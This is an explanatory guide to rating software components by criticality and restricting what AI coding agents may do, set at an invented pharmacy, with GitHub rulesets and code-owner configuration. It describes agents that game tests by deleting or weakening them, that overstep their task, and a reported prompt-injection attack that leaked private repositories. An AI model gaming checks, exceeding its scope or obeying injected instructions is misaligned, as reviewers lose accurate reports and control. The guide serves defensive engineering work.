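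Safety engineers have a similar requirement, which the car standard ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. A fault in a less critical part must not make a more critical part fail, whether by overwriting its memory, using up its processor time or sending it bad data. If engineers cannot rule this out, they have to develop both parts to the stricter class. Similarly, an older list of criteria from NASA, the US space agency, counted software as safety-critical if it ran on the same processor as safety-critical software and was not logically separated from it. NASA's current five criteria do not mention shared processors, but they include any software that contributes to a hazard, which would probably cover a program that could corrupt safety-critical software on the same processor.

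Under the card industry's guidance, a system is properly separated only if an attacker with administrator access to it could not affect the security of card data. The team can apply the same test to the number library by asking whether someone who controlled all 19,400 lines could change an amount or a dose. If not, those lines belong outside.

A redesign can also make a component less critical without splitting it. NIST suggests analysing criticality early enough to change the design, for example by adding a backup or an alternative path. At the pharmacy, login could sign each session entry with a key that is not kept in the session store, and the other components could reject any entry without a valid signature. Someone who controlled the store could then still log users out but could not forge a pharmacist's session, so the store could return to the middle level. The code that checks the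 signatures would become critical instead. The fictional pharmacy has not built this, so its session store stays at the high level.

NIST made a similar allowance for suppliers. If a product contains an operating system, the whole product is critical, but the supplier could limit its statement about security measures to the operating system.

### Control files

A control file decides how code is tested, approved or released, or what an agent may do. The pharmacy's ranking by function misses these files because no customer uses them. Tracing may also miss some of them. For example, a test for the dose-limit check does not run when a customer places an order. Changing the test leaves the check itself unaltered but makes a wrong change to the check more likely to get through. For each critical component, the team therefore also has to ask what someone could edit so that a wrong change goes unnoticed.

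| Control file | Example of a wrong edit at the invented pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Tests | The expected result for an overdose changes from "stopped" to "accepted" |
| Pipeline definition | The pipeline skips the dose tests to finish sooner |
| Code-owner list | Changes to the dose limits no longer need the pharmacist's approval |
| Agent instruction file | Every later agent reads that it may ignore failing dose tests |
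| Permission settings | The agent may run database commands without asking |
| Monitoring rules and logs | The refund alarm sounds at 5,000 refunds an hour instead of 50, or the record of who changed it disappears |

NIST and NASA disagree about whether checking tools count as critical. NIST's definition leaves out software that is used only for research or testing and doesn't run in live systems. NASA's software handbook includes the verification of safety-critical software among safety-critical functions. NASA's approach is better for a team that uses agents, because the same agent often writes the code and can edit the tests that check it.

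People with write access could always edit these files, but an agent may have a more immediate reason to. Its task often amounts to making the tests pass, and changing a test can be easier than fixing the code. OWASP describes agents that delete failing tests, loosen what a test requires, replace the code under test with a stand-in or write tests that expect the faulty result. This can happen without an attacker or any intent to deceive, because the agent may treat the test as one more file to fix. The reviewer then sees only passing tests.

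Agents also edit control files during unrelated work. OWASP warns that agents routinely change pipeline settings, unrelated tests and the files that pin package versions, while reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for. An agent asked to reword a product page, for example, can therefore weaken a critical component's protection in the same pull request.

Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, need particular care because coding agents read these text files at the start of their work. An attacker who gets one sentence into such a file can influence every later session without another prompt injection. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to the pipeline, and requiring a developer's explicit approval before an agent edits its own instructions.

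Many teams probably do not manage these files so carefully. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from a study of 10,008 public GitHub repositories. About 10% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and three-quarters of the matching pairs belonged to different organisations. These teams had in effect installed an outside package without recording where it came from. 58% of the files had never changed since being added, although some were new. Fewer than 1% declared limits on what the agent could do, compared with 33% of the pipeline files, but this comparison is weak because Madatha describes the program that searched for such limits as fragile. Madatha also proposes a tool for managing these files. Private company repositories may differ from the public ones he studied. The copying is his best supported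 finding because identical files are easy to detect.

To find control files beyond the obvious ones, the team can look for anything that runs automatically when someone builds, installs, tests or releases the software. OWASP treats all such files as security-critical. Each control file gets the highest level of any component it protects. A test for e-mail templates can stay ordinary, while the dose tests and any instruction file that covers the whole repository are rated high. If the dose tests are in their own folder, the team can protect them without slowing work on other tests. The code-owner list should also cover itself. Otherwise an agent could remove the pharmacist's name in one pull request and change a dose limit in the next.

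### What a trace can miss

Reading code does not reveal a dependency that the code never names. Suppose the payment component connects to the card company through a module that it loads while the program is running, and a settings file names this module. Someone who reads the payment code can see that it loads a module but not which one. The trace has to include the settings file and every module that the file could name.

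Shared database tables cause a similar problem. Suppose the dose-limit check starts reading tablet strengths from a table that the product pages component fills. Neither component's code refers to the other, so a map of which code calls which shows no connection. But an agent that corrects a strength on a product page could change which orders the check stops, so product pages would have to become a high component. Copying the strengths into a separate table that only the pharmacist can change would remove the dependency.

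Components can also affect each other by sharing a machine or a network. If product search runs on the same server as the dose-limit check and uses up the memory, the check may stop. If one system on a network without internal barriers handles card data, the card industry's security rules cover every system on that network.

The team can find many of these hidden dependencies by recording what each critical component opens while it runs, including files, modules, tables and network services. Anything recorded but missing from the list is a dependency the trace overlooked. *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild* notes that the form of slicing that follows a program as it runs covers only a particular input, and recordings have the same limitation. A month of recordings would probably miss the recall function that staff use once in three years, so the team has to run rare functions deliberately in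 a staging environment.

Access lists show which accounts could change the data a critical component reads, even if they never have. For each table the component reads, the team can list every account with write permission. In the tablet strengths example, that list would include the product pages component's account before anyone had made a mistake.

The team can also deliberately introduce an error in a staging environment, for example by making the old number library multiply every figure by ten, and then run the payment and dose tests. If any result changes, the separation is incomplete. Switching the library off would be a weaker test, because it shows only which components stop without it, not which ones accept a wrong figure.

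Another check is to trace forwards, from an ordinary component to everything it could affect. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) describes forward slicing, the equivalent for single programs, which shows how a change in one value affects the rest of the program. Tracing forwards can find dependencies that tracing backwards missed, because people draw the map from what they know. The owner of the product pages may remember a shared table that the owner of the dose-limit check has forgotten. If the map were complete, both directions would give the same answer.

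Some cases will remain doubtful. The card industry's default is to keep a system in scope until someone shows that it belongs outside. The PCI Security Standards Council says that attackers in past breaches commonly entered through a system the company had ruled out of scope, then moved from system to system until they reached card data. The pharmacy can likewise keep a doubtful component at the high level until its owner shows that a wrong change to it would not affect a critical one.

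## Deciding what an AI agent may do at each protection level

Every component and control file at the invented pharmacy now has a protection level, but the levels have no effect until the team decides what each one permits. For people, this mostly means deciding who must approve a change, but the team must first decide how much an AI agent may do.

### Five rights

The pharmacy chooses from five rights, each of which includes the ones before it:

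1. **No access:** The agent cannot open the component's code or data.
2. **Read only:** The agent can open and search them but cannot change anything.
3. **Propose a change:** The agent edits a separate branch and opens a pull request, which a person must approve and merge.
4. **Write after approval:** The agent makes the change itself once a person has approved that exact change.
5. **Write and release alone:** The agent makes the change and sends it to customers, with only automatic checks in between.

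The third and fourth rights both involve a person's approval, but an agent that can only propose never has a credential that could alter the main branch or the live system. An agent that writes after approval does have one, so the pharmacy must make sure the agent runs what the person approved. For example, an engineer might approve a command that corrects 300 delivery addresses. If the command fails, the agent might rewrite it and run a version that nobody has seen.

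The list ranks rights by how much an agent can change, which is a poor guide to what it can reveal. An agent with read-only access to the order database could not alter any orders, but if it also had a way to send data out, it could copy every customer's name and medicines to a public web page. The team therefore has to choose rights over code and rights over live data separately.

No agent at the pharmacy is allowed to change permissions, because it could then give itself any of the five rights. On GitHub, this power belongs to the top role, Admin.

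A right in this sense is an action the pharmacy's systems allow or refuse. A line in the agent's instruction file, such as "do not edit the payment code", is only a request. *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to coding agents from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends writing such rules but warns that they do not guarantee the result.

### How an agent differs from a human author

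Agents work much faster than people and produce much more. According to AWS, a single agent can open dozens of pull requests across a company's repositories in an afternoon and spread a flawed pattern through them before anyone notices. At the invented pharmacy, a developer who misunderstands how refunds are rounded might repeat the mistake in two files before a colleague corrects her, while an agent making the same mistake could repeat it in 40 files by lunchtime. On the live system, an agent may run its next command before an engineer has read the result of the last one. An alarm that would stop a person in time may come too late to stop an agent, which is a reason to require approval before the change.

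An agent that uses its developer's credentials often has far more access than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a developer who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the developer can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

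Prompt injection lets an outsider use access that an agent has but doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. AWS recommends giving an agent's tools their own credential with narrow permissions, instead of the developer's, which limits what an attacker can do this way.

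Agents also go beyond their task when no attacker is involved. AWS lists this risk as "scope creep", where an agent asked to fix one bug might also restructure the code around it or disable an unreliable test. AWS sells a coding agent, Kiro, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem, but it doesn't say how often it happens. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

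People usually have a reason to stay within their authority even when nothing stops them. A pharmacy employee who looks up a neighbour's prescriptions knows that an audit could cost her the job. An agent "has no fear of audit", as Parkinson and colleagues put it, so the limits on it have to work without its cooperation.

### Keeping agents out of critical code or letting them propose changes

The most cautious policy is to keep agents out of critical code altogether. An agent that cannot open or edit the payment code cannot put a fault in it, even if an attacker manipulates the agent's instructions. The pharmacy then does not have to rely on a tired reviewer to catch faults the agent introduces. The developers who maintain the dose-limit check would also keep writing it themselves, which probably helps them understand it.

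The disadvantage is that agents could not help find faults in the code where faults matter most. An agent that can read the dose-limit check might notice that it mishandles medicines measured in drops. If it can also propose changes, it could write the missing test and a fix.

A ban is also hard to enforce. A developer can describe the problem to a chatbot in her browser, retype the answer and submit it as her own work. The pharmacy would then have AI-written code in a critical component and no record of where it came from. If an agent submits the change from its own account, the reviewer at least knows that an AI wrote it.

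Letting agents propose changes keeps most of the benefit of using them, and a pull request changes nothing for customers until a person merges it. This safeguard depends on the person actually checking the change, and on the pull request being harmless while it waits. A push can start automatic tests, which run the code the agent has just written. If the test machine holds a credential for the live servers, the agent could reach them before anyone approves the change. The pharmacy therefore has to keep such credentials off the machines that test proposals.

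The case for a ban is much stronger for live customer data, because an agent rarely needs real patients' records to write or test code. A staging environment filled with invented patients is usually enough. The pharmacy therefore lets agents propose changes to most critical code but gives them no access to the live data it handles.

### Controls by author or by component

The team also has to decide which changes need stricter approval. It could tighten the rules for every change that AI helped to write, or for every change to a critical component, whoever wrote it.

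A rule based on who wrote the code makes some sense. Agents have the unusual weaknesses described above, and AI allows a junior developer to submit code that she could not have written and may not understand. Requiring a senior colleague's approval would mean that someone with more experience reviews that code before it reaches customers.

But the rule works only if the team knows which changes AI helped with, and the team often has to rely on developers to say so. The rule also covers too much where AI use is common. At Google, for example, it would apply to most new code, so reviewers would again spend their time on harmless changes. It would also give a tired developer's manual edit to the dose limits a lighter review than an agent's spelling correction.

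Amazon's retail business provides a real example of this choice, although accounts differ on what it chose.

### The Amazon retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. Business Insider and the Financial Times used internal documents to report on the company's response, and Amazon disputes part of the coverage.

According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report, Amazon's Dave Treadwell introduced temporary controls on roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Treadwell, a senior vice-president in charge of e-commerce services, told staff that a trend of incidents had emerged since the third quarter of 2025. During what the report called a 90-day reset, engineers would need two people to review their work before making a change. They would also have to use an internal tool for documenting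 and approving changes, and an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages linked to AI coding* adds that Amazon told the owners of these systems, along with their directors and vice-presidents, to audit all changes to live code in their organisations.

Both outlets also give figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The internal review reportedly named Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as one of the main contributors. On 5 March, US orders fell by 99%, a loss of 6.3 million orders. An engineering team had released a change to the live system without the formal documentation and approval process. Neither outlet links that change to AI.

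According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Financial Times report, Treadwell said that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before release. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* that the first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

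Amazon responded on its website that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was user error, unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let the error spread too far. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

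Amazon's denial and Business Insider's report could both be true. Amazon denied having a new rule for engineers who use AI, while Business Insider described a rule for important systems that would apply equally to changes typed by hand. Amazon's statement does not mention that rule. The denial does directly contradict the sign-off rule reported by the Financial Times, and outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. The newspaper relied on internal messages and documents, at least one of which changed before the meeting, while Amazon sells AI coding tools and has an interest in protecting their reputation.

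On either account, a rule based on components would have been a better response than a rule for AI-written code, because it would cover every change to a critical system. If Amazon is right, a rule for AI-written code would have caught none of the outages. If the newspapers are right, the larger outage, which lost over 50 times as many orders as the other, came from a change that had skipped approval and had no reported link to AI. A component rule still might not have prevented both outages, since two reviewers could have believed the same outdated wiki.

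If the 90 days began with the meeting, they ended in early June. Neither Amazon nor the press appears to have reported whether the extra reviews reduced outages or continued afterward. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a later memo to Amazon's engineers, recommends measuring their work by long-term outcomes instead of by how much they use AI. The memo concerns how managers judge engineers, so it is only weak evidence about how Amazon now controls changes.

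### The expected loss from harmful changes

A simple sum shows why the component matters so much. The expected loss per week is the number of changes, multiplied by the share that are harmful and undetected, multiplied by the cost of each one. Suppose the same agent works on two components of the invented pharmacy during a busy period, with automatic tests but no human review:

| Component of the invented pharmacy | Changes a week | Harmful and undetected | Cost of each | Expected loss a week |
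|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 100 | 0.1% | £2,000 | £200 |
| Payment | 20 | 0.1% | £500,000 | £10,000 |

The agent is equally reliable on both components and makes fewer changes to payment, but the expected loss from those changes is 50 times as high. To match the other component's expected loss of £200, the pharmacy would have to cut the share of harmful, undetected payment changes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000.

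Having a person review every change to the product pages is hardly worth the cost. At five minutes each, the 100 changes would take a little over eight hours a week. Even if the reviewer caught every harmful change, she would save the pharmacy £200, or about £24 for each hour of her time. The pharmacy could instead let agents release these changes on their own and have someone check a sample afterwards to see whether the 0.1% figure is still accurate.

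For payment, two extra checks in a row would achieve the fifty-fold reduction if each caught about 86% of the harmful changes that reached it. The first would miss 14%, and the second would miss 14% of those, leaving about 2%. This works only if the second check catches the kinds of mistake the first one misses. Otherwise, two reviewers who both misunderstand the refund rules could approve the same bad change.

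The pharmacy could not confirm from experience that only 1 in 50,000 changes was harmful and got through. At 20 changes a week, that rate would mean one such change about every 48 years, so several years without a loss would prove very little. A limit on the loss from each harmful change is easier to verify. If a separate control limited that loss to £10,000, the expected loss from payment would fall to £200 a week, even if the agent and its reviewers did not improve.

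The sum treats harmful changes as accidents that happen at a steady rate. An attacker who can influence the agent would instead aim for the most damaging change available. On a product page, this might be a link to a fake payment form or a script that copies customers' passwords, either of which could cost far more than £2,000. When an agent adds a new link or script to something customers see, the pharmacy therefore blocks its release until a person approves it. Without this restriction, product pages would need a higher protection level.

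Calculating an expected loss also requires a monetary value for every harm, and the pharmacy has no sensible value for a fatal overdose. It therefore strictly limits what an AI agent may do to the dose-limit check without doing that calculation.

### Fixed rights or rights for each task

Fixed rights are easy to write down and inspect, but the team has to set them before it knows what the agent's next task will be. Parkinson and colleagues describe the risks of making them too broad or too narrow. If the rights are broad, an injected instruction can use the ones the current task doesn't need. If they are narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and its user tends to agree so that the work can continue. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove that users approved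 them out of fatigue.

In the GitHub example, a read-only token limited to one repository would have prevented the attack on the private repositories, but it would also have kept the agent from fixing a failing build if the developer had asked for that next.

A team can avoid this by granting rights when a task starts and removing them when it ends. Someone other than the agent still has to judge what rights each task needs, and they may grant too many or too few.

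Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permanent rights and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner set in advance. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful rights use more of it. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The agent can see how much of the budget each right would use, so it can look for a way to do the task that uses less, or give back a right that it no longer needs.

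The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of abilities, such as access to untrusted text, sensitive data, and a channel for sending information out or changing something in the same session. The system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three abilities and 3 when it has two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request.

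Suppose an agent at the invented pharmacy reads customers' complaints, which could contain anything, and then looks up a customer's order. It now has two of the three, so the system would not let it send an e-mail or pay a refund for the rest of that session. A hidden instruction in a complaint might still mislead the agent, but the agent could not leak the order or pay a thief. Giving up access to the order would not lift the restriction, because the details would still be in the agent's memory. The restriction ends only when the session ends and the system wipes that memory.

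Nobody has yet shown how well this system works in practice. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so its designers would have to give it a reason. The weights are also judgements rather than direct measurements of risk.

The pharmacy can use several of these ideas without the prices. It sets a fixed maximum for each component, grants each task only the rights it needs within that maximum, and withdraws them when the task ends. It also refuses the forbidden combination. An agent rewording product pages therefore cannot edit the payment code, even on a branch, although another agent may be proposing a payment change at the same time.

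### The pharmacy's agent rights

In general, agents at the invented pharmacy may release ordinary changes on their own, write to middle-level components after approval, and only propose changes to high-level ones. If a pull request affects several components, the strictest of their limits applies to the whole request. Otherwise an agent could include a payment change in a pull request for product pages and release both.

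The pharmacy is stricter about control files, which include the deployment pipeline's files, the code-owner list and the agents' own permission settings. Agents may read these files but may not propose changes to them, because one careless approval might remove the limits on everything else. Engineers have to edit them by hand, which is a small burden because the files rarely change. Tests are an exception because agents are useful for writing them. An agent may propose changes to a critical component's tests, but only in a separate pull request from the code being tested, so that it cannot quietly weaken a test to get its own code approved.

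Agents have no access to the live systems behind the high-level components. If a bug puts the wrong address on 300 orders again, an agent can write the repair command and try it on invented orders in the staging environment, but an engineer has to run it on the real ones. This will make some repairs slower. The restriction doesn't apply to the setting for the number of payment copies, which is at the middle level.

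| Part of the invented pharmacy | Protection level | Agent's highest right over code and settings | Agent's highest right over the live system and its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product search, product pages and e-mail templates | Ordinary | Write and release alone, if the tests pass | Read only, without customers' details |
| Number library, outside the critical module | Ordinary | Write and release alone, if the tests pass | Not applicable |
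| Setting for the number of payment copies | Middle | Write after approval | Write after approval |
| Critical module of the number library | High | Propose a change | Not applicable |
| Login, payment and dose-limit check | High | Propose a change | No access |
| Session store and order database | High | Propose a change | No access |
| Tests for high-level components | High | Propose a change, in a separate pull request | Not applicable |
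| Deployment pipeline and other high-level control files | High | Read only | No access |

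## Setting the limits in the code repository

The invented pharmacy has a written policy on what agents may do, but an agent can ignore it. The pharmacy therefore enforces the policy through its code host, the service that stores the repository and can refuse a push or a merge. Its host is GitHub, which has two systems for such rules, older branch protection rules and newer rulesets. The pharmacy uses rulesets because GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes them as the recommended way to protect branches.

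| Protection level at the invented pharmacy | Agent's highest right over code | What GitHub requires before a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Write and release alone | A pull request and passing tests |
| Middle | Write after approval | The same, plus one approval from a named team |
| High | Propose a change | The same, plus two approvals from named people or teams |
| High, control files | Read only | The same as other high files, and only listed engineers can push a change at all |

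A branch ruleset covers the whole main branch, so the differences between levels have to come from rules about files and folders. The pharmacy therefore keeps each component in its own folder. Under the pharmacy's policy on mixed changes, a pull request that changes both a product page and the payment code needs the payment team's approvals.

### The code-owner file

A code-owner file lists patterns of file names, each followed by the people or teams responsible for the matching files. The pharmacy's file might look like this:

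```
# High-level components
/dose-limit-check/            @invented-pharmacy/pharmacists
/number-library/critical/     @invented-pharmacy/dose-developers
/payment/                     @invented-pharmacy/payment-team
/order-database/              @invented-pharmacy/data-team
/login/                       @invented-pharmacy/security-team
/session-store/               @invented-pharmacy/security-team

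# Control files come last, so that no other line overrides them
AGENTS.md                     @invented-pharmacy/security-team
/.github/                     @invented-pharmacy/security-team
```

The `.github` folder holds the deployment pipeline's files and the code-owner file. The code-owner file has no line for product search, product pages or e-mail templates, so they have no owner.

GitHub's *About code owners* explains how the file takes effect:

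1. A developer or agent opens a pull request.
2. For each changed file, GitHub finds the last matching line in the code-owner file. It uses the version on the branch that would receive the merge, so a pull request cannot remove its own reviewer.
3. GitHub asks the owners on that line for a review. If the pull request is a draft, it waits until someone marks it as ready.
4. If the team has turned on the rule that requires owners' approval, GitHub blocks the merge until an owner approves.

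Without the rule in step 4, the file only triggers review requests. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced the feature, years before coding agents, as a way to find the right reviewer automatically. This may be why most mistakes in the file leave code unprotected instead of locking it.

The commonest mistake is probably a general pattern in the wrong place. Suppose the web team adds this line at the bottom of the invented pharmacy's file, because it keeps the text of product pages in files ending in `.json`:

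```
*.json                        @invented-pharmacy/web-team
```

The maximum doses are in `/dose-limit-check/limits.json`. That file now matches two lines in `CODEOWNERS`, and GitHub uses only the last match, so a web designer can approve a new dose limit and GitHub will not request a pharmacist's review. Moving the web designer's line to the top of `CODEOWNERS` would solve the problem. Other mistakes are just as easy to miss.

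| Mistake in the code-owner file | Result on GitHub | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A line has a pattern but no owner | The matching files lose the owner that an earlier line gave them | Add an owner or delete the line |
| Two owners of the same files are on separate lines | Only the owner on the last line counts | Put both on one line |
| A line breaks the syntax rules | GitHub skips the line | Open the file on GitHub, which highlights errors |
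| A team's name is wrong, or the team lacks write permission | The files get no owner | Correct the name or grant the permission |
| No line covers the code-owner file | One pull request can remove an owner, and the next can use the gap | Give the `.github` folder an owner |
| The file is in the main folder, and someone adds another in `.github` | GitHub uses the one in `.github` and ignores the original | Keep a single file, in `.github` |

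A code-owner file also cannot require two owners to agree, because one approval is enough even when a line names several owners. Rulesets have a separate rule for this, described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. A company can name up to 15 teams, give each its own file patterns and require up to ten approvals from each. The pharmacy uses this rule to require one approval from a pharmacist and one from the dose developers for any change to the dose-limit check. The two teams should share no members, because one person's approval might otherwise count for both. The rule is in the repository's settings, so no pull request can change it.

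Both methods require reviewers to have write permission. A pharmacist who doesn't write code therefore needs permission to push to unprotected branches before her approval counts. This goes against the principle of least privilege, but the rules on the main branch limit the damage.

### Approvals that outlive the code, and people who can skip the rules

By default, an approval can remain valid after later edits. A pharmacist might approve a new limit of 3,000 milligrams, and an agent might then push another commit that changes it to 30,000. Her approval still counts unless the team has chosen one of two settings.

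The stricter setting cancels approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw. The milder one keeps old approvals but requires someone other than the person who pushed last to approve the result. GitHub recommends the stricter setting to teams worried about someone adding unapproved content to an approved pull request. It also suits the invented pharmacy better because the milder setting would require an approval for every pull request to the main branch, including spelling corrections that agents should be able to release alone.

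The stricter setting creates extra work on a busy branch. Someone else's merge can change what a pull request would do, which cancels its approvals even though its author has changed nothing. When agents merge many changes a week, a pharmacist may have to approve the same dose limit twice.

An agent with write permission may also be able to dismiss an absent reviewer's objection to its work. In July 2026, GitHub added a ruleset option to restrict dismissals to specific people, teams or apps, and the pharmacy should select only people.

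Administrators are harder to restrict. Under the older branch protection rules, they are exempt unless the team turns on a setting called "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". A ruleset instead has a bypass list, which can include roles, teams and apps. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes an option that lets people on the list merge without meeting the other rules but still requires them to open a pull request, which leaves a clear record. The same page shows that a new ruleset starts as "Disabled", so its rules have no effect until the team enables it.

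Even with an empty bypass list, administrators can get around the ruleset by editing or deleting it. The invented pharmacy can only keep the number of administrators small and make sure that none of them is an agent.

### Rules that block a push

Branch rules apply to the main branch, so an agent can still edit a control file on its own branch and propose the result. To make control files read-only for agents, the pharmacy needs a push ruleset, which makes GitHub reject any push, on any branch, that changes a listed path. The pharmacy lists the `.github` folder and the agent instruction files, and adds the engineers who maintain them to the bypass list.

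Push rulesets are available for private and internal repositories, but not public ones. The list can hold up to 200 paths of up to 200 characters each. The rules also apply to every fork (a separate copy of the repository on GitHub), so an agent can't avoid them by working in a copy. But a push rule checks only which account is pushing and which files have changed, so it treats a correction the same as sabotage, and a change typed by an engineer the same as one made by an agent on her laptop.

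GitHub lets a team add everyone with the "write" role to the bypass list. This is convenient, but it would probably let the agents bypass the limits too.

### Required checks and signed commits

GitHub's branch protection can allow a merge even if a required check has not run, because it accepts the statuses "skipped" and "neutral" as well as "success". If someone edits the invented pharmacy's pipeline so that the dose tests run only on weekdays, a Saturday pull request could merge without them. The team can reduce this risk by preventing agents from editing the pipeline files and by making the required check fail when the dose tests do not run.

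Checks can also pass on outdated code. Suppose one pull request changes the dose file from milligrams to micrograms while another adds a limit in milligrams. Each passes its tests alone, but the combination is wrong by a factor of a thousand. GitHub's strict option prevents this by requiring each branch to include the latest main branch before merging. However, updating a branch can cancel approvals under the stricter approval setting. A merge queue tests each approved pull request together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it, so authors don't have to update their branches by hand.

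GitHub is also previewing a rule that blocks a merge if test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, falls by more than a chosen amount. This could catch an agent that deletes a failing test, but it would not catch one that changes the test's expected result, because the same code still runs.

Anyone can put any name in a commit's author field. To show that a commit is hers, a developer can sign it with a private key that only she holds, and GitHub can verify that the signature matches her account. If the team requires signed commits on the main branch, GitHub rejects commits without a valid signature.

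A valid signature shows which key signed the commit and that nobody has altered the commit since, but not whether the code is right. If an agent on a developer's computer can use her key, its commits also carry her signature, so the record shows the wrong author and looks more reliable than it would without a signature.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

Most of these rules depend on who is acting. If an agent uses a developer's GitHub account, it has her place on bypass lists and reviewer teams. It could edit any control file she is allowed to edit, or approve another agent's pull request in her name. If the agent has its own account, the pharmacy can give it fewer permissions, find everything it changed, and shut it off during an incident without locking the developer out.

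A company can use a GitHub App to give a program its own identity and permissions on GitHub. The invented pharmacy doesn't include its agents' identities in any reviewer team or bypass list. For middle- and high-level files, it counts only approvals from named teams, so an agent's approval has no effect.

Giving an agent its own account can make it easier for a developer to approve work she asked the agent to do. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but it may treat her as an independent reviewer if the agent opened the pull request from its own account. To preserve separation of duties, the system has to record who asked for the change and exclude that person's approval.

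### GitHub's limits on its Copilot cloud agent

GitHub has built such a rule into its Copilot cloud agent, which takes a task, works on GitHub's servers and opens a draft pull request. Only people with write permission can start the agent, and GitHub never passes it comments from anyone else.

The agent can push to only one branch. If someone mentions it on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. The agent cannot run Git's push command itself and has to use a restricted push function. It also cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

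The person who requested the work can approve the pull request, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, so another person has to approve it as well. On a branch that requires no approvals, the requester can merge the agent's work alone.

Copilot signs its commits and appears as their author, with the requesting developer as co-author. Each commit message links to a log of the agent's session, so a reviewer can see how the agent produced the change. When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody requests each task, so GitHub attributes its pull requests to the person who set up the schedule, and that person cannot approve them.

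These limits control where the agent can push and what happens after it pushes, but not which files it edits on its branch, so it could still propose a change to the dose limits or a pipeline file. GitHub says branch protections and required checks apply to the agent. The invented pharmacy should confirm that its push ruleset also applies, by asking Copilot to make a harmless edit to a control file and checking that GitHub rejects it.

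Copilot's limits are stricter than the pharmacy's own policy in one respect. The pharmacy lets agents release ordinary changes on their own, but a person has to merge everything Copilot writes. Merging 180 ordinary changes a week would take an hour and a half at half a minute each. That is not much time, but a person merging that many changes is unlikely to read much of what they merge.

### Running tests before anyone has looked

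When Copilot pushes code, the repository's workflows, the automated steps that run tests, scans and releases in GitHub Actions, do not start by default. Someone with write permission first has to inspect the changes and click "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats Copilot in this respect like an outside contributor to an open-source project.

In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip this step, so that workflows run as soon as Copilot pushes (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). An agent that breaks a test at 6 p.m. can then see the failure and fix it that evening instead of waiting for someone to approve the run the next morning.

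The risk comes from the credentials a test machine may hold. GitHub warns that unreviewed code could gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets stored for its workflows. Someone could hide an instruction in a bug report, and the agent might then write a test that copies those secrets to a public page. The test would run before anyone had looked at the pull request.

Letting workflows start without approval is much safer in a repository where they hold no valuable credentials and can only read the code. The invented pharmacy already keeps live credentials off its test machines. But this setting applies to the whole repository, so a forgotten workflow with a powerful token would also start automatically. The pharmacy should leave the approval step on while its critical and ordinary code share a repository.

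### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, instead gives the agent no write access. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the system's designers chose this because they assume the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. An agent that corrects a team's documentation every night, for example, asks for changes, and a separate job carries out the ones the team has allowed.

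For a pull request, the process has five steps:

1. The team writes a configuration that lists the kinds of request the agent may make and how many of each.
2. The agent reads the repository and edits its own temporary copy. It records a request to open a pull request in a structured output file, with fields for details such as the title.
3. After the agent stops, ordinary programs check the request against the configuration. They also filter the text for secrets and unwanted web addresses.
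4. A separate job, which has permission to write, takes the agent's edits as a patch, a file that lists the exact differences. It applies the patch to a new branch.
5. The job pushes the branch and opens the pull request, as a draft unless the team has chosen otherwise.

An injected instruction can still change what the agent requests, but it cannot, for example, make the agent delete a branch, because the agent has no credential to do so and the job does not accept deletion requests. The approach works well for code changes, where a delay of a few minutes rarely matters.

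The job also rejects large patches. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists default limits of 100 files, 1,024 kilobytes and one pull request per run, all of which teams can raise. These limits stop an agent from rewriting half the repository, but not from making a harmful one-character change to a dose limit.

Protected files are a more useful restriction. By default, the job refuses a patch that changes any of these:

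| Kind of file | Examples | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Package lists | `package.json`, `requirements.txt`, `go.mod` | They decide which outside code the software installs |
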